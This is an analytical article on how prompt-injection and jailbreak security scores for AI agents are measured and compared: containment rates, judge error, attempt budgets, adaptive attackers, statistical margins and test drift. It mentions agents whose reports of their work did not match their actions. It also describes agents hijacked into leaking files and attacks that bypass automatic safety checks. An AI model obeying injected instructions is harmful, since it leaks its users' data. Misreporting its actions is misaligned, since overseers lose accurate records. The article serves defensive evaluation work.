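None of these verdicts establishes a breach, and where each belongs in the event record depends on what the guardrail was inspecting. A DENY for an incoming invoice shows only that somebody delivered an attack. If the DENY is for the agent's call to its email tool, it shows that the agent attempted something the guardrail classifies as unsafe, and the buyer's own rules determine whether the action was forbidden.

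Test suites can use finer scales than "allow" and "block". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a four-point scale in its draft RiskRubric suite. A buyer still has to find out which events each point covers. On any such scale, a middle verdict like "partly successful" might describe an agent that looked for the folder and gave up, one that tried to send it and failed, or one that sent half of it, which is the only clear breach of the three.

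### Three containment rates from the same 100 attacks

Suppose a tester delivers 100 attacks to agent A. Forty of them influence the agent, and in 20 of those cases it attempts a forbidden action. A guardrail stops 15 of the attempts, and the other five end in breaches. The vendor can now truthfully advertise any of three containment rates:

- 95%, because 95 of the 100 attacks ended without a breach.
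- 87.5%, because 35 of the 40 attacks that influenced the agent ended without a breach.
- 75%, because the guardrail stopped 15 of the 20 forbidden actions that the agent attempted.

The 87.5% figure is the containment rate in its usual sense, but it may include attacks that the defences didn't stop. In 20 of the 35 contained cases, the agent went no further, perhaps because it couldn't find the folder. If the vendor counted only the 15 attacks that the guardrail stopped, the rate would be 37.5%.

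Now suppose the tester delivers the same attacks to agent B, which has a more resistant model and a weaker guardrail:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks delivered | 100 | 100 |
| Agent influenced | 40 | 10 |
| Forbidden action attempted | 20 | 6 |
| Action stopped | 15 | 3 |
| Breach | 5 | 3 |
| All attacks that ended without a breach | 95% | 97% |
| Influencing attacks that ended without a breach | 87.5% | 70% |
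| Attempted actions stopped | 75% | 50% |

Agent B has fewer breaches, but it looks worse on two of the three rates because its model rejects most attacks before they need to be contained. A buyer choosing between the finished agents should use the rate over all attacks. The other two rates are more useful to an engineer deciding whether to work on the model or the guardrail.

A buyer who wants only a guardrail for a model it already has needs a test that gives both guardrails the same set of attempted actions. The share of attempted actions each guardrail stopped may be a misleading comparison, because A's was tested on 20 attempts and B's on six. B's six had also got past a more resistant model, so they may have been harder to catch.

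### The same problem in published research

Results in academic papers are no easier to compare. Shahriar and colleagues examined 86 papers on threats to agents and counted 124 benchmarks or datasets, 93 of which were used in only one paper. Of the 31 used in more than one, only four were built exclusively for agent security. They conclude that nobody can rank two injection defences by their published numbers alone, and that both would have to be run again.

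An attack success rate, or something equivalent, was the headline result in 66 of the 86 papers. Researchers measured these rates at different points in the agent's operation. On the WASP benchmark, attacks succeeded up to 85.7% of the time at an intermediate stage but only 16.7% of the time from end to end. AgentPoison reports an 81.2% success rate for retrieval, when the agent fetches the poisoned material, and 62.6% for the whole attack. In the event record, a retrieval rate belongs near delivery, and an intermediate rate is usually better evidence of influence or attempts than of breaches.

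Other papers count an attack as successful once a malicious entry gets into the agent's memory, even if the agent never acts on it, or if any one of several versions of a prompt works. Two papers report the same average success rate, 84.30%, for different events in different sets of tests. Shahriar and colleagues recommend that researchers state the denominator and the condition for success, and report the end-to-end rate alongside any rate for an earlier stage of the attack. They also want researchers to report how well the agent did its ordinary work under the same attack, which only 19 of the 66 papers did.

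Competitions can also use narrower definitions of success. In the public contest described earlier, where most attacks had to stay hidden from the user to count, Gray Swan recorded 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts, or about 3%. Under that rule, if an agent had forwarded the contracts folder and then told its user, the contest would not have counted the breach. Counting such visible breaches would require the logs.

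### Merged categories and the records to request

Once a vendor has merged several outcomes into one category, a buyer can't separate them from the total. Suppose two vendors each report that 95 of 100 attacks "failed". For agent A, 60 of the 95 had no influence, 20 influenced the agent without leading to an attempt, and the guardrail stopped 15. For agent B, 94 had no influence and the guardrail stopped one. If a software update accidentally disabled both guardrails, the same test would produce 20 breaches for agent A and only six for agent B, a difference the buyer couldn't have predicted from the published 95%.

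The b3 benchmark also merges different outcomes into one score. Lakera explains that b3 tests each model at three levels of defence. At the highest level, a separate judge model reviews the response and sets the vulnerability score to zero if it finds a violation, whatever the main scorer found. A zero at this level can therefore mean either that the tested model resisted the attack or that it obeyed and the judge model caught it. The lowest level uses the same system prompt without the review, so comparing the two levels shows roughly how much the review contributed. The buyer needs the log to know what happened in a particular run.

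A buyer who wants to rebuild the event record should ask each vendor for:

- the text of every attack, where it entered the system, and how many attempts the attacker had;
- every tool call the agent made, with its arguments and result;
- each guardrail verdict, with the mode, the threshold and the results of the individual detectors;
- what the application did after each verdict, including when the guardrail failed to respond;
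- the state of files, mailboxes and accounts before and after the attack;
- the time of each action, alert and repair;
- the written definition of a breach, and the judge's verdict on each event.

Some tools already record the results of individual tests. In a training exercise in F5's *AI Runtime*, the user opens a red-team report that gives the details of every attack prompt and can be filtered to show the successful ones. Users of b3 can see the score of each sample. CrowdStrike logs its analysis whether or not it blocks the content. With other products, customers have to save the results themselves. Datadog's own pages don't show the verdicts it returns through its HTTP interface, so a tester who doesn't save them as they arrive may have no record to share.

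A table with the number of attacks that reached each of the six events would be enough to recalculate all three containment rates. Vendors may object that attack texts are valuable and that publishing them would help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold the texts, but the table wouldn't include them.

### How judge errors change a score

Even a complete record depends on the judge who decides which events were breaches. Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real breaches that the judge labels as breaches, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other outcomes that the judge wrongly labels as breaches. If *a* is the true breach rate, the score will on average be:

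expected score = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

TPR × *a* is the contribution from breaches the judge catches, and FPR × (1 − *a*) is the contribution from false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one judge can make two equally secure systems look different. Half the attacks on each system truly succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. On the first system, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so in 100 attacks it would catch 38 of the 50 breaches and add eight false alarms, for a score of 46%. On the second, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, so it would catch 45 breaches and add 15 false alarms, for a score of 60%. The judge's errors create the entire 14-point gap, and a vendor who disclosed only the judge's 80% accuracy would not reveal this.

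In practice, judges' error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Another study found that measured success rates fell as responses got longer, which may also have been due to judge error. Jailbreak studies seldom report a judge's error rates for each model.

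If the tester knows the error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*a* = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first system this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for the second it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal 0.5. Epidemiologists call this method the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. Because the tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from a sample of events labeled by people, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which events to label to make that interval as narrow as possible.

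### When the correction fails

The correction is impossible if TPR equals FPR, because the judge then flags harmless events as often as breaches and the formula divides by zero. It is unreliable when the two rates are close. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of two percentage points in the score becomes one of 20 points in the corrected rate.

It can also fail if the tester estimates the judge's error rates on one system and applies them to another. In the example above, using the first system's rates for both would give the right answer for the first, 50%, but 73% for the second, since (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 is 0.73. The false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

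Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting different models' scores with one shared set of error rates can reverse their ranking. The experiment concerned exam questions, not security. On biology questions, one judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 but 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5, and the shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, sharing the rates sometimes gave a worse comparison than leaving the scores uncorrected.

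Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model. The PPI++ method does this by design. For each model, it starts with the rate that people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts differ between the full test and that sample. PPI++ performed better with poor judges in the simulations, but it needs human labels for every model compared.

Judge errors are also harder to correct for when breaches are rare. Suppose the true breach rate is 2%, and a good judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. On average, the judge will report a breach rate of 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the reported breaches will be false alarms. If the tester's labelled sample puts the FPR at 0.07, the corrected breach rate comes out slightly below zero, which is impossible. In a test with 1,000 attacks, it would be simpler for people to review all 67 or so reported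 breaches and a sample of the remaining attacks to look for any breaches the judge missed.

### Checking what the agent actually did

For many attacks on agents, software can check the outcome without a judge model, such as whether the contracts folder is in the outgoing mail, whether a payment left the account or whether a file still exists. This is more reliable than asking a model to read the agent's account of its work. When the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three agents for data leaks, the agents' claims did not always match their actions, and reviewers found gaps in how the automated judges interpreted events (Singapore AISI, 2026).

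These checks also make mistakes, and the same formula applies to them. A program that looks for exact copies of the contracts would miss an agent that pasted their terms into the body of an email. The program would also need a real or realistic mail system to inspect. Shahriar and colleagues found nine studies of threats to agents in which the tools were only simulated. Such a test can show that the agent tried to send the folder, but not whether the company's mail server would have stopped it.

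Whether a disclosure counts as a breach can also depend on company policy. For example, a person or judge model needs the policy to decide whether a colleague in another department should have received a salary figure. In the Singapore and Korea tests, nobody attacked the agents, but they often finished their task while looking up information they didn't need or disclosing it to the wrong recipient. A tester should therefore also run the same tasks without attacks. If the invoice agent sends contracts to the wrong person in two of 100 ordinary runs, some of the five breaches in agent A's test may have had nothing to do with the attacker.

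## Testing whether a difference between two scores is real

Two vendors can agree on what a breach is, judge every event correctly, and still publish scores that differ for reasons unrelated to security. One tester may have allowed the attacker more tries or used a more skilled attacker. The difference may also be due to chance, because each score comes from a limited number of attacks. A buyer should first check whether the two tests allowed the same number of tries and used equally skilled attackers, because a margin of error doesn't account for differences in either.

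### How many tries the attacker gets

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

(1 − *p*) is the chance that one try fails, and (1 − *p*)^*K* is the chance that all *K* tries fail. If each try succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, 18% in ten and 87% in a hundred. An invoice agent that ignores 98% of malicious invoices would probably still forward the contracts folder to an attacker who sent a hundred.

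Publishers choose different values of *K*. In VentureBeat's comparison of disclosures from four model developers, Anthropic reported results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and for 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use, while OpenAI reported a single score. The security company Alice counts a scenario as failed if any of three runs fails, which would turn a 2% failure rate per run into a 5.9% failure rate per scenario.

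Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a study of Llama 2, a chat model from 2023. The study reported that a new jailbreak succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an established one. But for each request, the new method collected 392 responses and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established method collected only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

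They also sent 160 requests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without a jailbreak. They set the model's randomness high and collected 50 responses per request. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, though with a different judge. These models are long out of date, but the same counting error would distort a comparison of current ones.

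The formula can't always convert one vendor's score to the number of tries another vendor used, because scenarios differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose attacks on agent A succeed 2% of the time in every scenario, while attacks on agent B always succeed in two scenarios out of 100 and never in the others. Both agents have a single-try attack success rate of 2%. With 100 tries per scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack rises to 87% for A and stays at 2% for B.

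Gray Swan's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% with 15 attempts, is compatible with a single-attempt rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The rate would be about 0.6% if every scenario were equally vulnerable, and 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest. A buyer should therefore ask for the results at one attempt as well as at fifteen.

The number of tries to use depends on the attacker the buyer is worried about. A criminal who sends one malicious invoice to each of ten thousand companies gets one try at each, while a competitor who wants the buyer's contracts can keep sending invoices until somebody notices.

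### How hard the attacker works

Many tests replay a fixed list of attacks, but an adaptive attacker usually succeeds much more often. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected malicious instructions from real websites and tried them on browser agents. The unchanged instructions worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. An automated attacker then revised each failed instruction based on the agent's response, with up to 64 tries, and the success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

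Some of that increase may come from the extra tries. If the unchanged instructions had independent 0.49% and 4.00% chances of success on each try, 64 tries would produce success rates of 27% and 93%. These are upper limits for repetition alone, because the same instruction would probably fail every time on some tasks. A tester can separate the effect of extra tries from the effect of adapting the attack by replaying the original attack as many times as the adaptive attacker tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this control for jailbreak studies.

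Retests of published defences have also found large gaps between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 defences, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on one small model, where the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones, so a ranking based on a fixed list of attacks may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

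Adaptive attacks sometimes succeed less often than standard ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules outside the model about what an agent's tools may do. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, and the adaptive attack, which the researchers wrote by hand, succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker who can adapt can also reuse the standard attack, so 2.6% is not a fair estimate of Progent's weakness. It shows only that this particular adaptive attack was no improvement. Progent may still be a strong defence, since its developers reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks they designed.

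An adaptive attack that learns from its successes can also fail because it never has a first success. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist injection, reports trying an attack tool of this kind. Against most combinations of model and defence, the tool had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, and a vendor with the same result shouldn't either.

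Calling an attack "adaptive" is an incomplete description without the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the full budget. A leaderboard from the research organisation FAR.AI, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports the attacker's effort directly by ranking models on what it would cost to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. An insurer might find a dollar figure easier to use than a success rate, although this one concerns dangerous answers, not hijacked agents.

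### What two public competitions found

People are still the most inventive attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models. Only about 3% of the attempts succeeded, but participants got every model to commit every type of violation the competition covered.

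The organisers then built a benchmark from the winning attacks. A single query succeeded on between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. A buyer could therefore learn something about the order of the models from the one-query results, but hardly anything from the ten-query results. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had had weeks to learn what worked, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate.

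In the 2026 competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The share of scenarios ever broken therefore depends heavily on how long a contest lasts and isn't comparable across contests of different lengths.

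Participants could choose which model to attack but saw only anonymous labels. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the organisers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, so the ranking probably reflects differences between the models. The exact percentages are less reliable because a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

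The ranking changed when the organisers turned the contest into a fixed test by rerunning 2,679 winning attacks on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest in the contest, was no longer last. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Cisco's report *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) also found that models ranked differently when attackers had a whole conversation instead of a single prompt.

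A score also depends on which model the fixed attacks were collected against. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A vendor could therefore get a nearly perfect score for a strong model by testing it with attacks collected against weak ones.

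### Whether the gap could be luck

FrontierBreach, PromptArmor's test of agents doing office work, is useful for practice because PromptArmor publishes a 95% margin of error with each rate. If somebody repeated the test many times with fresh attacks of the same kind, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The rates are 7.6% ± 3.8 for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% ± 4.2 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 2.4% ± 2.2 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

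The margin for the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Astra and Fable, that gives √(3.8² + 4.2²), or about 5.7 percentage points.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Margin | Plausible range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.2 minus Astra | 2.4 | ± 5.7 | −3.3 to 8.1 |
| Astra minus Carbon | 5.2 | ± 4.4 | 0.8 to 9.6 |
| Fable 5.2 minus Carbon | 7.6 | ± 4.7 | 2.9 to 12.3 |

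The range for Fable and Astra includes zero, so this test doesn't show which of them is more secure. It doesn't show that they are equally secure either, since Fable's true rate could be eight points higher than Astra's or three points lower. If the true rates were the published ones, a tester would need about 2,200 independent trials per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until somebody runs a test that large, a buyer might reasonably treat the two as tied and choose on price or benign task completion.

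Carbon appears to be more secure than both. Its published range (0.2% to 4.6%) overlaps slightly with Astra's (3.8% to 11.4%), but the range for the difference between them stays above zero, because two rates are unlikely to both be off by their full margins in opposite directions. A buyer who only checked whether the published ranges overlap would miss this difference.

The result for Carbon and Astra is still fairly weak. If the models were equally secure, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and anyone who makes many comparisons will find some gaps like it. The leaderboard's 22 models form 231 pairs, so about 12 pairs would look different at the usual 5% threshold even if all the models were equally secure. A buyer should choose the shortlist before looking at the scores, or require stronger evidence for each pair. A common rule is to divide the 5% threshold by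 the number of comparisons. For three comparisons the threshold is 1.7%, which Carbon's lead over Fable meets and its lead over Astra narrowly misses.

The same calculation is useful when scores are given as percentages but the counts behind them are small. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a new attacker with a modest budget broke 6 of 80 scenarios, and an existing attacker broke 2. The new attacker broke three times as many, but the difference is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of almost 7, so it could be due to chance.

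### When the same case counts several times

These margins assume that the trials are independent, and it is unclear whether FrontierBreach's are. Every rate on the leaderboard is a multiple of 1/210, rounded. Gemini 4 Argon's 4.3%, for example, is 9 out of 210. PromptArmor may have run 210 different cases and given each a single verdict, or it may have run 42 cases five times each and counted every run. The label "k=5" fits either reading. The rates rule out 42 cases with one verdict each, because no whole number of cases out of 42 comes to 4.3%.

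The difference matters because five runs of one case tell a tester less than single runs of five cases. If an agent falls for a malicious instruction once, it will probably fall for it again. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of runs per case, and *ρ* measures how similar the results of a case's runs are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With 42 cases, five runs each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 210 runs are equivalent to 70 independent trials. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to 42, because the four extra runs of each case add no information.

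Margins grow with the square root of the design effect. PromptArmor's published margins are about what 190 independent trials would give, for strong and weak models alike, so they seem to make little allowance for repeated cases. If there were in fact only 42 cases, the margins for the three comparisons would widen as follows:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Published margins | *ρ* = 0.25 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
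|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.2 minus Astra | 2.4 | ± 5.7 | ± 8.0 | ± 9.8 |
| Astra minus Carbon | 5.2 | ± 4.4 | ± 6.2 | ± 7.6 |
| Fable 5.2 minus Carbon | 7.6 | ± 4.7 | ± 6.7 | ± 8.2 |

At a *ρ* of 0.25, only Carbon's lead over Fable would remain convincing, and at 0.5 none of the differences would. Comparing the models case by case could narrow the margins again, but that requires the individual results. A buyer should ask PromptArmor for the number of distinct cases before relying on Carbon's lead.

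A *ρ* of 0.5 is plausible. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, although only around 1% of all attempts against the Claude models had succeeded. After one success, the chance of a second is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), so a *p* near 1% and a repeat rate of 50% give a *ρ* of about 0.5. This is a rough estimate from a different test, and PromptArmor could calculate the real figure from its own logs.

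Attacks with different wording can also be near-copies. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but one family of 63 nearly identical winning attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that a bigger collection may contain the same attack repeated. A vendor that advertises 10,000 attacks should therefore say how many distinct kinds it has. If the attacks come in groups of 25 with a *ρ* of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 10,000 attacks provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones.

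*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example of a report that obscures the unit it counted. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 described 328 prompts, four of which produced a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The rate of harmful responses would have mattered most to users, since responses are what they receive, but it can't be calculated from the report.

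### When no attack succeeds

Vendors often report that no attack got through, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of independent trials. If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no breaches in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, so after *n* clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. An invoice agent that withstands 300 attacks probably has a breach rate below 1%, but the test can't distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero.

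Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, calculates how many trials without a breach a tester needs to limit the risk of passing an unsafe system to 5%. If "unsafe" means a breach rate of 1%, the tester needs 299 clean trials. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995, and a rate of 0.01% requires 29,956. By that standard, a test with 520 prompts is large enough to rule out a 1% rate, but a system with a true rate of 0.1% would complete it without a breach 59% of the time.

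Comparing two systems' breach rates takes far more data than putting a limit on one system's rate. If one system has a breach rate of 1% and another has half that, a tester needs 3,679 trials per system for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or 4,670 if the test must also be able to detect a change for the worse. Kaur examined eight widely used test suites for language models, with between 250 and 2,100 items each. At those rates, their chance of detecting the halving ranged from 15% to 59%. The suites differ in what they measure, and the rates are Kaur's assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. If a vendor claims to have cut breaches from 1% to 0.5% after testing 500 attacks per version, the difference is only two or three breaches.

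A test with no breaches can also be weaker evidence of security than a test with a few. If vendor A reports no breaches in 100 trials, its true breach rate could be as high as 3%. If vendor B reports three breaches in 1,000 trials, its true rate is probably below 0.8%. A buyer who preferred A for its perfect score would be favoring it for running fewer trials.

Counting every attempt in an adaptive attack as a separate trial can overstate the sample size. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that refined its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but an output filter in application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the filter's leak rate below 0.02% per attack if the attacks were independent, but they were not, because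 the attacker based each round on the ones before.

Kaur argues that the unit in such a test is the whole campaign, from a fresh start until the attacker gives up. If the 15,000 attacks had come from 50 campaigns of 300 rounds each, the tester could say only that fewer than about 6% of similar campaigns would succeed. The filter may well be excellent, but showing that would take more campaigns, preferably with different attackers.

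A clean result also covers only attacks like those tested. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes how Anthropic commissioned a test of Auto Mode, a setting in its Claude Code agent that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of runs.

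If all 720 runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the breach rate at about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, the limit would be about 4%. Rehberger's result is far above both limits but doesn't contradict them, because it came from an attack outside the 72 scenarios. More runs of those scenarios would have lowered the limit but would not have helped the testers find Rehberger's attack.

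### Attacks that break every system

A high success rate doesn't make a test more informative. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of insecure agents and 90% of secure ones. Whether or not it breaks the invoice agent, the buyer learns nothing about which kind the agent is, because each result is as likely for a secure agent as for an insecure one.

Kaur expresses this as a ratio. If *q*₁ is the chance that a campaign breaks an insecure system, and *q*₀ is the chance that it breaks an acceptably secure one, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is insecure by:

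(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

If a red team breaks 90% of insecure systems and 10% of secure ones, a campaign is 0.1/0.9 times as likely to fail against an insecure system as against a secure one. One failed campaign therefore divides the odds that the system is insecure by nine. If the red team breaks 90% of insecure systems and 85% of secure ones, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, and even five failed campaigns in a row divide the odds by only about 7.6. A buyer can't work out either break rate from a published attack success rate, because that figure depends on both the strength of the attack and the weakness of the systems tested.

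Testers can estimate *q*₁ by attacking a system they know to be insecure, such as the same agent with its defences switched off. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report the results. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is secure enough.

*Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes how the cloud company Lambda built an attack-and-defence contest. Lambda tried each scenario with a strong attacker against a weak defender, then with a weak attacker against a strong defender, and kept only the scenarios that separated the skill levels. It rebuilt one early scenario because attackers could win by persistence alone.

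FrontierBreach passes a minimal version of this check, because its rates vary so widely across models that its attacks clearly don't affect them all alike. But the models with low rates may not be the safer ones in a buyer's own office, and a larger sample of the same attacks wouldn't show whether they are.

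## Reusing a score for a later version or another deployment

A security score describes one system as it was when somebody tested it. Suppose a company approved the invoice agent in May because it had a good score. By August the vendor has updated the agent, and the personnel department wants to use it as well. The company can reuse the May score only if nothing that affects it has changed. Four things may have:

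- the model or agent, if the vendor has moved to a newer version;
- the attack set, if the tester has added or replaced attacks;
- the configuration, such as the system prompt or the guardrail's settings;
- the data and permissions around the agent, such as access to personnel files.

A new attack set can change the score without changing the agent's security. The other changes can make the agent safer or more dangerous, sometimes without affecting the published score.

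### A fall and recovery shared by three developers

F5's archive shows how easily a changed test can pass for a changed model. F5 Labs published these CASI scores in 2026, with higher scores meaning stronger resistance:

| Model | Developer | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
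| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |

GPT-5.4 Nano's score fell by almost 17 points between May and June, then returned to about its May level by August. A buyer who checked in June might have cancelled a purchase because of the temporary drop.

Changes to the models themselves are an unlikely explanation, because three unrelated developers would have had to weaken their models in the same month and repair them two months later. The similar size of the changes also suggests a common cause. The OpenAI and Alibaba models' CASI scores were about three times as far below 100 in June as in May, and Haiku's was nearly four times as far. In August, all three scores were about 35% as far below 100 as in July.

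F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) argues that only the makers of closed models can truly repair a model after release. Yet it gives GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose files anyone can download, a CASI of 74.65, up from 46.58 a month earlier in F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026). Unless F5 reached GLM-5.2 through a hosting service that had added protections, the most likely explanation is that the test became easier.

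F5's monthly commentaries don't explain the fall or the recovery. F5 Labs' *Topic Bridge* (2026) introduces a new attack and notes a decline for all the models in its June chart, but doesn't connect the two. The notes under the June table describe Anthropic's models as having "softened slightly". In August, F5 said that scores in general can shift because providers can update system prompts, classifiers and safety controls without changing a model's name. That does happen, but it is a poor explanation for so many models' scores moving together. A year earlier, CalypsoAI had been clearer, attributing a fall in average scores to its new attack pack.

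### Correcting for a changed test

A tester can correct for changes in the test by running a few unchanged reference systems through it every month. If their scores move, the test has probably changed, and the size of the movement suggests how to adjust the other systems' scores.

F5 doesn't publish such a correction, but its figures for July and August allow a rough one. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B can serve as references, since both are open-weight models and neither company can alter a copy that somebody has already downloaded. Nemotron lost 16.32 points in July and 5.35 in August, or 33% as many. Qwen lost 18.87 and then 6.82, or 36% as many. On average, then, an unchanged model should have lost 34.5% as many points in August as in July:

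expected August score = 100 − 0.345 × (100 − July score)

| Model | July | Expected in August | Actual in August | Actual minus expected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.43 | 97.40 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.61 | 97.62 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 76.08 | 91.75 | 91.68 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 82.68 | 94.02 | 92.37 | −1.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 71.11 | 70.28 | −0.83 |
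| GLM-5.2 | 46.58 | 81.57 | 74.65 | −6.92 |

Grok 4.3's score rose 54 points from July to August, and according to the correction, the whole gain came from the test. Its successor, Grok 4.5, scored 45.20 in August, 25 points below Grok 4.3 on the same test. Comparing that result with Grok 4.3's July score would wrongly suggest a 29-point improvement.

New attacks would normally lower the scores of some models more than others. A nearly constant proportion, across models that scored anywhere from 16 to 93, looks more like a change in how F5 weighted or counted the attacks. This proportion is also why the correction multiplies scores instead of adding points. The two references gained 11 or 12 points each, and adding that many to Haiku's July score would put it above 100.

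### Where the correction fails

The method works badly when a new test affects models unevenly. Between May and June, the points lost by GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-397B tripled, but GPT-5.4 Mini's rose by only a third, from 12.89 to 17.07. Tripling Mini's May loss predicts a June score of 61.33, but F5 measured 82.93. Mini may have improved a lot that month, or the June test may have suited it, and the reference systems' scores aren't enough to tell which.

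The correction missed GLM-5.2's August score by almost seven points, even though that model's weights are public too, which gives an idea of the likely error. Adding GLM-5.2 as a third reference would lower the expected score for Grok 4.3 to about 67.5, and Grok would then appear to have improved by nearly three points. A buyer shouldn't base a decision on a corrected difference that small.

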